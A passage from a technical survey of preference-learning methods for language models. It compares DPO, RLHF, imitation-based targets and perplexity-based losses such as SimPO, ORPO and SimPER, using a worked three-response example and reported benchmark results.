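With unlimited labels on all three pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference rates equal the true ones. The rates of 0.731 for B over A and for C over B, and 0.881 for C over A, fix the gaps between implicit rewards at 1, 1 and 2. At β = 1 these are also the gaps between log-likelihood ratios. If fine-tuning multiplies A's probability by k, it must therefore multiply B's by 2.718k and C's by 7.389k. The new probabilities have to sum to 1:

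0.6k + 0.815k + 0.739k = 2.154k = 1, so k = 0.464.

| Response | π_ref | Human reward | Log-likelihood ratio | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.768 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 1.232 | 0.34 |

This policy is the RLHF optimum, and k is 1/Z. DPO doesn't need to compute Z because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1. The implicit rewards equal the human rewards minus β log Z, which is 0.768 here, so DPO recovers the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

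If the three pairs are equally common, the average loss falls from 0.693 before training to 0.510 at the optimum. It can't go lower because people disagree about each pair, so no model can predict every label.

The agreement with RLHF holds for other values of β. At β = 0.5, the log-likelihood ratios must differ by 2, 2 and 4, which gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as the RLHF optimum at that β. The predicted preference rates and the loss are the same for both values of β. If a model can represent any distribution, developers therefore can't determine the right β from preference labels and have to choose it on other grounds.

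So DPO and RLHF share a population optimum, which is the weakest of the three senses of "the same optimum". This result holds only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the labels link all the responses, and the language model can represent π*.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well each method reached this shared target. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO used the classifier itself. PPO's reward then contained no error, so the gap must come from optimisation. In another experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time with DPO and 57% with PPO. Most later comparisons have found the opposite. Swamy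 and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source studies in which methods that train on fresh samples beat purely offline ones such as DPO.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The same algebra works in reverse for any policy π that can produce the same responses as π_ref. If we solve the RLHF problem with π's implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref), the optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), which equals π. Since π already sums to 1, Z equals 1 and the optimum is π itself.

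Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that DPO loses no generality. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the predicted preferences nor the RLHF optimum. If β > 0 and π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is β times a log-likelihood ratio. There cannot be two, because if policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by c(x), then π′ = π · exp(c(x)/β). Both policies sum to 1 over responses, so exp(c(x)/β) must equal 1 and c(x) must be zero, which makes the two rewards identical.

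Implicit rewards can therefore represent any pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences. Using them also removes a difficulty for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues argue that policy-gradient estimates can be very noisy unless β log Z is subtracted from the reward. RLHF systems have to estimate that term, but the implicit reward already has it subtracted.

But the correspondence holds for any policy, so it is not evidence that a policy is good. Suppose a faulty training run gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At β = 1, its implicit rewards are 0.288, −1.099 and 0, and the policy is exactly the RLHF optimum for them. Yet this reward ranks A, the response people like least, first and predicts that people prefer C to A 43% of the time instead of 88%. A model trained on random labels, or trained to write in rhyme, would also be optimal for its own implicit reward. Only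 the fit to preference labels connects r̂ with what people want.

The implicit reward also depends on the reference policy. The optimal policy of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 gives C the highest implicit reward relative to the original reference, but relative to a uniform reference, B would have the highest. Calculating the implicit reward of a fine-tuned model therefore requires the model it started from, and β to set the reward's scale.

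### Equivalence when the model class is limited

Swamy and colleagues prove two equivalence theorems that allow for limited model classes and finite data. They describe RLHF as two projections, where projecting onto a set means choosing the member closest to a target.

RLHF first projects the preference data onto the available reward functions by fitting the Bradley–Terry model with maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL divergence from the labels to the predicted preferences. It then projects the best policy for the fitted reward onto the available policies by minimising the reverse KL divergence, as the previous section derived. DPO projects the data directly onto the policies by minimising the forward KL divergence.

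The first theorem leaves out the reference policy, sets β = 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy. The direct method then fits the Bradley–Terry model with log π(y|x) itself as the reward. The theorem states that if the available reward functions are exactly the log-likelihoods of the available policies, RLHF and the direct method give the same policy.

1. Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. If π̂ is the direct method's solution, the fitted reward is therefore log π̂.
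2. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy is proportional to the exponential of the reward. For the reward log π̂, this is π̂.
3. π̂ is one of the available policies, so the reverse KL projection leaves it unchanged.

In the running example, both routes give A, B and C the probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. These are more extreme than the RLHF optimum because no reference policy favours A.

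The second theorem, which restores the reference policy, is that RLHF and DPO have the same solution. Its proof multiplies the reference-free solution by π_ref to obtain the DPO solution, but the printed equation omits a normalising constant. In the example, the products sum to 0.194, and dividing by this number gives the earlier values of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The omission is harmless because it only shifts the implicit reward by a constant for each prompt.

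The theorems depend on these assumptions:

- The reward class matches the log-likelihoods of the policy class. An ordinary reward model can output any number, while the exponentials of log-likelihoods sum to 1, so the match can only hold up to a constant for each prompt.
- Both stages of RLHF, and the direct method, reach their exact optimum.
- Each loss has a single minimiser. Otherwise the theorems equate sets of solutions.
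- RLHF and the direct method use the same preference data and the same Bradley–Terry loss.
- For the second theorem, the policy class contains two particular policies, the best for the DPO loss and the best for the reference-free loss, where "best" means among all distributions. This is a realisability assumption.

The listed conditions do not require people's preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferences are cyclic, both methods fit the same wrong model and reach the same wrong policy. The conditions also do not require much data or good coverage. But when the data leave some responses uncompared, many policies may fit equally well, and the theorems do not guarantee that two training runs will select the same one.

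The methods are equivalent in the second of the three senses, meaning that they have the same solution within a limited class. This requires the classes to match, as a variation on the running example shows. Suppose the policy can't distinguish B from C, so training must multiply their probabilities by the same factor. With unlimited labels and β = 1, each method gives A the following probability.

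| Method | Annotators see each pair equally often | Annotators see pairs sampled from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with an unrestricted reward model | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| RLHF with a reward model that must score B and C alike | 0.265 | 0.311 |
| DPO | 0.265 | 0.311 |

With an unrestricted reward model, RLHF learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy that the limited policy class allows. DPO has to compromise between the preference rates for B over A and for C over A, so the policy it learns depends on how often each pair appears in the data. RLHF reaches the same compromise if its reward model has the same limitation.

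The last two rows agree even though no available policy fits the preferences exactly, which means realisability fails. This suggests a different condition for the second theorem. If the reward functions match β times the log-likelihood ratios of the available policies, again up to a constant for each prompt, the three-step proof works with the reference policy included and without assuming realisability.

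Developers commonly build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the assumption of matching classes is more realistic than it looks. But two networks with the same architecture may not be able to represent the same functions once the output layer of one is replaced. They may also differ in which functions they can easily be trained to represent. In Swamy and colleagues' own tests, methods that should have been equivalent produced different results.

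They also prove a closer equivalence for a variant of SPIN, a method that treats human demonstrations as chosen responses and the model's own samples as rejected ones. When the loss is linear instead of logistic, the samples contribute nothing on average. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising or lowering the log-likelihood of every response in proportion to how often the model produces it has no net effect. The expected gradient is then identical to that of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. This holds for any model class, though sampling noise still makes individual updates differ.

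### When the log-ratio is the right form

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives the log-likelihood ratio from the KL penalty. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to justify it with Bayes' rule instead of reinforcement learning. If learning some fact about a response, such as that it is safe, turns the prior π_ref into the posterior π, then π/π_ref is proportional to the probability of that fact given the response. They rescale this ratio to sum to 1 and call the result the differential information distribution. In the running example it is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

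Their main theorem assumes that chosen responses come from π_ref and rejected responses from some other policy π_l. Given two responses, the odds that the first is the chosen one are then

[ π_ref(y₁) / π_l(y₁) ] / [ π_ref(y₂) / π_l(y₂) ].

The Bradley–Terry model therefore holds automatically, with log(π_ref/π_l) as the reward. Won and colleagues further require that

π_ref / π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β,

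where π* is the target policy. In words, the target must improve on the reference in the same direction as the reference improves on the source of the rejected responses. Under this condition, they prove that fitting preferences recovers π* only if the reward has the form β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant.

The condition also determines which distribution rejected responses should come from. In the running example with β = 1, π_l should give A, B and C the probabilities 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. Developers sometimes debate whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly worse. On this account, the difference between chosen and rejected responses should match the improvement developers want.

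This claim is about population optima. Won and colleagues assume that the data cover every response and that every policy gives every response nonzero probability. "Uniquely optimal" is also relative to the target policy. For any π_ref and π_l, the condition holds for one target, π_ref · (π_ref/π_l)^(1/β) after rescaling, and DPO will converge to it. That doesn't show that the target is a desirable policy, just as having an implicit reward doesn't show that an arbitrary policy is desirable. If the preferences reflected the target's own probabilities instead of its improvement over the reference, the same reasoning would make β log π the right reward.

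Won and colleagues compared these two possibilities by training Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, at four values of β. A separate reward model gave higher scores to the models trained with the log-likelihood ratio. They conclude that the preferences encode improvement over the reference. Another possible explanation is that the reference policy keeps a model close to fluent text when the data are limited. In a synthetic test with categorical distributions, the log-likelihood ratio also came closer to the target than four rival losses, but Won and colleagues had constructed the data to satisfy the theorem's condition.

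They also link the power law to a condition on the policies, that the gap between the log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses grows from π_l to π_ref to π*, with each gap "sufficiently larger" than the last. If each gap only had to be larger, the link would fail for three or more responses. For example, the log-ratios of A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 2 for one step and 0, 1 and 4 for the next. Both steps would put every pair in the same order, but no single β would relate them.

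Won and colleagues use the same framework to explain why DPO often makes chosen responses less likely than before training. They suggest that, because instruction-following involves many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety, the differential information is spread over many responses. Learning it would then flatten the policy and take probability away from its most likely responses, which tend to include the chosen ones. On both datasets, the differential information had higher estimated entropy than the reference policy (464 to 696 against 375 on UltraFeedback, for example), and the likelihood of chosen responses fell during training.

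If chosen responses come from π_ref, however, the fall needs no such explanation, because the average log-likelihood ratio over samples from π_ref is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for every policy other than π_ref. The running example also contradicts the proposed link with entropy. According to Won and colleagues, differential information with lower entropy than the reference policy should go with a sharper policy. In the example, the differential information has an entropy of 0.83 and the reference policy 0.90, but the optimal policy has an entropy of 1.09, so training has made the policy flatter than the reference. An example with three responses may not be representative of real text, and Won and colleagues claim the link only qualitatively, without a proof.

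Regardless of the theory, their comparison of DPO with a variant shows that a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is not in itself a sign that training has failed. The variant adjusts each update to raise the likelihood of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. It answered knowledge questions better than DPO but mostly followed instructions less well. On the instruction-following benchmark Arena-Hard, it won 24.0% of comparisons after training on one dataset, against 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO at different values of β. After training on another dataset, Magpie-Pro, it won 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%.

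### Other losses with the same target

The logistic loss is only one way to get the likelihood ratios right. For the pair of C and A, the optimum multiplies the odds by 7.39, which is the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Any loss whose minimum requires this factor, and the corresponding factor for every other pair, has the same population optimum as DPO.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a family of losses called Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), which includes DPO. A Bregman divergence, such as squared error, measures mismatch and is zero only when two quantities agree. Every loss in the family has the target policy as its optimum, and none requires a reward model or the value of Z. Kim and colleagues say that *f*-PO, an earlier generalisation, cannot combine simple computation with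 the same guarantee.

The members of this family are again equivalent only in their population optima, so they can still produce different policies in practice. In Kim and colleagues' results, members of the BPO family improved on DPO in both win rate and the variety of the output. BPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions.

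## Alignment as imitation of preferred responses

RLHF and DPO both treat a preference as evidence about a reward. Some researchers instead treat it as evidence about the distribution of responses a well-trained model should give. On their view, training should reproduce that distribution rather than maximise a score.

### Training on the chosen responses

The simplest likelihood objective is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. It ignores the rejected ones and minimises the average of −log π(y_w|x). This minimises forward KL to the data, so the population optimum is π_chosen, the distribution of chosen responses. The reference policy is used only to initialise training.

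Minimising this loss also minimises the perplexity of all the chosen responses taken as one text. The average of the individual responses' log-perplexities has a different optimum, because it divides each response's negative log-likelihood by its length and so gives short responses more weight. If a two-token and a four-token response each make up half of the chosen responses, supervised training gives both a probability of 1/2, but the average log-perplexity is lowest when the short one has a probability of 2/3.

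In the running example, suppose annotators see each of the three pairs equally often. C beats B with probability 0.731 and A with probability 0.881, so it makes up (0.731 + 0.881)/3, or 0.54, of the chosen responses. The table compares this target with others that follow from the same rewards.

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses, all pairs equally common | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
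| Chosen responses, pairs sampled from π_ref | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| exp(r), rescaled (uniform reference, β = 1) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

These are population values, so more data would not reduce the difference between them. How often a response wins depends on its reward and on the responses it competes against. When all pairs are equally common, C appears in two pairs out of three, so its share of wins cannot exceed 2/3 even if it always wins. When both responses come from the reference policy, no response's share can exceed twice its reference probability, so C's share is at most 0.2 whatever its reward.

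### Annotators as probability distributions

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, use the rejected responses too. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses, and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p*(y₁) / ( p*(y₁) + p*(y₂) ).

Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule, and it is the Bradley–Terry model with log p* as the reward. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of every pair therefore learns log p* up to a constant. In the running example, p* is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A language model can also learn p* directly, with log π(y|x) as the reward, as in the reference-free method that Swamy and colleagues analyse. The population optimum of this method is p*, which equals the RLHF optimum at β = 1 only if the reference policy is uniform. In a synthetic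 test with a two-peaked p*, a small reward network recovered both peaks from 32,768 comparisons.

Dumoulin and colleagues show that the meaning of DPO's optimum depends on how annotators behave. If they follow the Luce rule, choosing between responses in proportion to their probability under a distribution p* attributed to the annotators, DPO converges to π_ref · p*^(1/β), normalized. This is the RLHF optimum for the reward log p*, and it generally differs from p*. If annotators instead judge how much a response improves on the reference policy, with β log(p*/π_ref) as their reward, DPO recovers p* exactly. Both descriptions can fit the same labels and trained policy with different choices of p*, so preference labels alone cannot settle which is right.

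Wrong assumptions about annotators can also produce bad policies. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on long sentences and used it as a synthetic annotator. Under the Luce rule, it preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, although it would almost never have written a short one. Because there are far more possible long sentences, each gets a smaller probability. Raising each probability to the power 1/length, which gives the reciprocal of perplexity, reduced the preference for short sentences to about 5% of the time.

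Pooling annotators causes a second failure. One person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, but the dataset does not record who made each choice. Suppose the first person's implicit distribution over iced, lukewarm and hot coffee is 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the second person's is the reverse. With equal numbers of labels from each, lukewarm coffee beats either alternative 54% of the time. Fitting the Luce rule to these labels gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.31, so the model outputs lukewarm coffee most often, although neither person likes it much.

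Dumoulin and colleagues found the same problem with text. When they mixed labels from an annotator who liked short sentences with labels from one who liked long sentences, the trained model produced many medium-length ones. This did not happen when a single annotator liked both lengths. In the coffee example, they separated the two annotators without knowing who had made each choice, but their method required the correct number of groups in advance and failed on the language task.

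### Guarantees for learning a target model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) studies how quickly training can recover a target distribution from comparisons. It assumes that a target language model π* exists and that people prefer responses in proportion to π*(y|x)^γ, for some γ > 0. This is again the Bradley–Terry model, with γ log π* as the reward. In the running example, γ = 1 gives the same target as the Luce rule, while γ = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 and fits the labels equally well.

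The paper proposes three ways to learn π*.

- Preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE) minimises −log σ(γ log π(y_w|x) − γ log π(y_l|x)).
- Preference distillation fits a reward model, then trains the policy to reproduce the preference probability that the reward model predicts for each pair.
- Reverse KL training fits a reward model, then maximises its expected reward plus γ times the policy's entropy.

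For PMLE and distillation, *Beyond RLHF* proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ K · (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where π̂ is the trained policy, n the number of labelled pairs, |Π| the number of available policies and K a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. The coverage coefficient C compares errors on responses from π* with errors on responses in the data. If the data never include a response that π* often gives, C can be infinite and the guarantee is empty. The theorem also assumes realisability. Under these conditions, doubling the data halves the bound.

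The upper bound on error for reverse KL training depends on coverage only through the reward model. This bound is smaller if the set of reward models is much smaller than the set of policies. *Beyond RLHF* presents the difference as theoretical confirmation that RLHF-like methods outperform DPO-like ones. But a smaller bound does not prove a smaller error, and the advantage disappears if the reward model has to be as flexible as the policy.

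The target differs from the RLHF optimum. For a fixed β, the RLHF optimum depends on π_ref however many labels there are, and as β approaches zero, its probability concentrates on the best response. *Beyond RLHF* calls this a dilemma and adds the entropy term to resolve it. In the running example, no β makes the RLHF optimum identical to the target at γ = 1, but at β = 0.5 its forward KL from the target is only 0.003.

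The theorems leave out the reference policy, but the practical versions add a penalty of β · KL(π‖π_ref). In reverse KL training, this penalty moves the optimum to a weighted geometric mean of π_ref and π*, proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+γ)) · π*^(γ/(β+γ)). With β = γ = 1, the probabilities in the example are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.34, close to the RLHF optimum at β = 1.

*Beyond RLHF* compares each method with its nearest existing counterpart on summaries of Reddit posts. REBEL, the counterpart to distillation, fits log-likelihood ratios to differences in reward by minimising squared error. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each method's summary better than a human-written one.

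| Method | Separate reward model | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| PMLE | No | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| Reverse KL training | Yes | 73.0 | 84.0 |

The new methods beat their counterparts by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points, while having a reward model makes a difference of more than 20 points. In a separate test on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter model, PMLE reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7% for DPO. This gain may not come from the different target, because PMLE, unlike DPO, also samples fresh responses to compute its KL penalty.

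### Preference collapse and preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to the RLHF optimum because it multiplies the odds from human preferences by the odds under the reference policy. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, while the reference policy outputs apples 90% of the time. At β = 1, RLHF multiplies the reference odds of 9 by the preference odds of 7/3, which gives odds of 21, or about 95% apples. This happens even if the reward model is perfect. No positive β gives a 70/30 split, because any positive reward gap in favour of apples pushes their share above 90%.

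The distortion favors the response that the reference policy favors, even when the majority prefers the other one. If π_ref suggested apples only 10% of the time, RLHF at β = 1 would raise this to 21%, far below the 70% who prefer them. A response that the reference policy almost never gives remains very rare after RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

Training maximises Σ π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)), where π_i is the probability the model gives response i and r_i is that response's reward. The aim is to find a regulariser R for which the optimum matches preferences, meaning that π_i is proportional to exp(r_i).

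1. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) has the same value for every response at the optimum.
2. If preferences match, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.
3. The first two terms are the second derivative of πR. Integrating twice gives R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum, because each adds the same amount to every policy's objective. The expected value of the remaining term, −log π, is the policy's entropy. This term must have a coefficient of exactly 1 to recover the 70/30 split in the fruit example. A coefficient of 0.5 would give about 84/16.

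A policy can match people's preferences between individual texts without matching their preferences between opinions. Suppose there is one way to recommend apples and ten ways to recommend oranges, and people prefer the apple text to each orange text 70% of the time. A policy proportional to exp(r) then recommends apples at odds of 7 to 30, or only 19% of the time. The reference policy, though biased, normally divides an opinion's probability among its possible wordings.

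This problem is larger for nonsense, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and a policy proportional to exp(r) gives every string some probability. When Xiao, Li and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with the plain entropy term, its output was unreadable and had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

The proposed remedy applies −log π only to responses with a reference probability of at least α, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. Among the responses that meet the threshold, the model's odds then match the preferences. In the running example, with α = 0.2 and β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.22, 0.61 and 0.17. The odds of B against A are correct, but C, the best response, is the least likely because its reference probability of 0.1 is below α.

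*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* reports the following results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at β = 1. Matching error is the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's predicted preference.

| Method | Matching error | Perplexity | Entropy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
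| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 227 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 0.56 | 256 |

The matching error falls by up to 30%, but the theory does not explain the other columns well. An entropy bonus should make output more varied, yet entropy fell, and responses more than doubled in length. If the threshold applied to whole responses, the method would be almost identical to RLHF, because at most three responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, and a response of 100 tokens will rarely come close. The results differ greatly from those of RLHF, which suggests that the code applies the threshold token by token, a case the theorem does not cover.

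### Whether RLHF already imitates the chosen responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF already imitates the chosen responses, without any correction.

1. They write a policy as π_ref · exp(r)/Z and fit it to the chosen responses by minimising forward KL. Its loss is −r(y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)).
2. In the sum, they replace π_ref with a distribution that gives y_w and y_l a probability of 1/2 each. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which is the reward-model loss in RLHF.
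3. They fit the final policy to π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z by minimising reverse KL, which is the policy optimisation step in RLHF.

The replacement in step 2 changes the optimum. In the running example with equally common pairs, the loss in step 1 is lowest when the policy equals π_chosen, which requires reward gaps of 1.64 between A and B and 1.58 between B and C. The loss in step 2 is lowest when both gaps are 1. RLHF at β = 1 therefore does not reproduce the distribution of chosen responses. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of supervised training to forward KL. They assume that supervised training has the same optimum as RLHF given full coverage and unlimited computation. The optima differ, so the direction of KL need not explain the weaker results.

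Direct imitation learning (DIL) trains the policy π to match π_chosen, the distribution of chosen responses, by minimizing reverse KL. This is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1 and log(π_chosen/π_ref) as the reward. The ratio π_chosen/π_ref is unknown, so DIL estimates it with losses that distinguish between two sets of samples. One version adds −f for each chosen response and exp(f) for each rejected response, where f = log(π/π_ref). Without other constraints, this loss is lowest when π/π_ref equals π_chosen/π_rejected, where π_rejected is the distribution of rejected responses.

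The policy therefore reaches π_chosen only if rejected responses are distributed like the reference policy's output. This condition fails even when both responses in every pair come from π_ref, because the rejected response is the one annotators judged worse. In the running example with equally common pairs, this version of DIL gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47, which match neither π_chosen nor the RLHF optimum. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues report that DIL outperforms existing methods on several benchmarks, but benchmark scores do not measure which distribution a model has learned.

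### Rejected responses as estimates of a normalising constant

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, give rejected responses a different role. Their target is the RLHF optimum π*, and they assume that chosen responses are samples from it. To learn π*, they minimise the negative log-likelihood of these samples under a model proportional to μ · (π/π_ref)^β, where μ is a distribution that they can sample from. The difficulty is its normalising constant, a sum over all possible responses. They estimate this sum from the chosen response y₀ and M samples from μ. With s(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

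−s(y₀) + log Σ exp(s(y_i)), summed over i = 0 to M.

With M = 1, this is the DPO loss, and the rejected response serves as the sample from μ.

If chosen responses are samples from π* and rejected responses come from π_ref, the loss recovers π* only at β = 1. In general, its optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β²). At β = 0.5, the probabilities in the running example are 0.00, 0.05 and 0.95, compared with 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 at the RLHF optimum. The same loss also describes a person choosing the best of M + 1 responses under the Plackett–Luce model. Under that assumption, it recovers the RLHF optimum for every β, as long as the selection of candidates does not depend on the person's choice.

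The likelihood interpretation suggests which rejected responses to use. Contrastive divergence, an older technique for estimating such constants, favours samples with high probability under the current model. Chen and colleagues' method, MC-PO, therefore selects rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(s), which favours "hard negatives", the rejected responses that the model still scores highly.

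This selection changes the target, because responses with higher scores are now more likely to be selected as the rejected one, which offsets part of the preference for them. If the logistic loss uses one rejected response selected this way, training converges to gaps in s that are half the true reward gaps. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(2β)), which at β = 1 gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 in the running example. Hard negatives may make training more efficient, but they also keep the trained policy closer to π_ref.

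Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset with several ranked responses per prompt. MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.8% on Arena-Hard, against 33.7% and 60.3% for DPO with randomly selected rejected responses. With three rejected responses per prompt, the win rates rose to 37.4% and 66.2% for MC-PO and to 34.4% and 61.2% for random selection. MC-PO takes about 30% more training time than DPO.

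Chen and colleagues also tested rejected responses that were copies of the chosen one with two tokens swapped. DPO trained on these pairs had a win rate of only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2. When the corrupted copy was one of several candidates, random selection gave 23.6% and MC-PO gave 29.0%. The choice of training pairs clearly matters in practice, but they did not measure whether the trained models came closer to π*.

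### The objection from reward maximisation

A policy that matches people's preferences also reproduces the responses they like less. In the running example, p* gives A 9% of the time, although 88% of people prefer C. In the fruit example, a model that suggests one fruit to each person and matches the 70/30 split suggests each person's preferred fruit 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always suggests apples does so 70% of the time. Even Dumoulin and colleagues say it is not obvious that p* would be a good policy.

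Xiao, Li and colleagues consider a different use, in which a restaurant chain asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The size of each group of customers matters here, so a model that always named the majority's choice would mislead the chain. But the model could state in a single response that 70% prefer one dish, instead of giving conflicting recommendations in proportion to public opinion.

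Labels also mix differences of taste with mistakes. If 12% of annotators choose a false answer because they did not check it, preference matching preserves their error as if it were a minority taste. Xiao, Li and colleagues accept this limit and require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

The objection does not always favour RLHF, because the reference policy can limit the reward RLHF achieves. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum in the running example has an expected reward of 1.06, compared with 1.58 for p*. RLHF achieves a higher expected reward than p* only once β falls to about 0.5. Lowering γ likewise moves the imitation target towards maximisation, and at γ = 0.1 the target assigns C a probability of more than 99.9%. The labels do not determine γ, so developers have to decide how much of people's disagreement a model should reproduce.

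## Perplexity as the objective, without a reward or reference model

Supervised training on the chosen responses needs neither a reward model nor a reference policy, but it ignores the rejected responses. SimPO, ORPO and SimPER also need neither, and they use both responses in each pair. All three build their losses from the average token log-probability of each response, so each loss depends only on the perplexities of the two responses.

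### Three losses

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, take β times the average token log-probability as the implicit reward. They also ask the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin γ. With |y| for the number of tokens in y, the loss is

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ].

One reason to drop the reference model is to save compute, since DPO has to run a second model to get the reference log-likelihoods. Another is that DPO's reward does not always match the likelihoods that guide generation. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

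DPO's defenders can reply that this is intended. At the RLHF optimum in the running example, C has a higher reward than B, but B is still more likely because the reference policy favours it. Average log-likelihood also matters mainly in beam search, which uses it to rank candidate texts. Meng and colleagues sampled their responses for AlpacaEval 2, and the chance of sampling a response depends on its total probability.

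Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a different problem. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses only, and the log-likelihood of the rejected responses rose as well. The supervised loss contains nothing to prevent this, so they add a penalty. Let p(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and let odds(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − p(y|x)). The loss is

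L_ORPO = E[ −log p(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) ) ].

The first term is supervised training, so ORPO can start from a pretrained model and skip the separate supervised stage. Hong and colleagues prefer odds to probabilities because using odds puts the same two responses further apart. If p is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the log-ratio of probabilities is 0.41 and the log-ratio of odds is 0.81. A milder separation is therefore enough to satisfy the penalty, and they consider this safer for a model that has not yet learned the task. These odds differ from the odds of producing the response. "It is Jupiter" has p = 0.5 and odds of 1, but the policy produces it only 6% of the time.

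SimPER has the simplest loss of the three:

L_SimPER = E[ −π(y_w|x)^(1/|y_w|) + π(y_l|x)^(1/|y_l|) ].

The objective contains no β, γ or λ. *SimPER* presents this as a way to avoid the effort of tuning them, and reports that SimPO's scores on MT-Bench, a small benchmark of conversations, vary considerably with γ and from model to model.

Perplexity makes the relation between the losses easier to see. P_w and P_l are the perplexities of the chosen and rejected responses. For each response, p = 1/P and the odds are 1/(P − 1). The numbers are for β = 2, γ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

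| Method | Loss for one pair | P_w = 2, P_l = 3 | P_w = 4, P_l = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −log σ( β log(P_l/P_w) − γ ) | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| ORPO | log P_w − λ log σ( log( (P_l − 1)/(P_w − 1) ) ) | 0.734 | 1.433 |
| SimPER | 1/P_l − 1/P_w | −0.167 | −0.083 |

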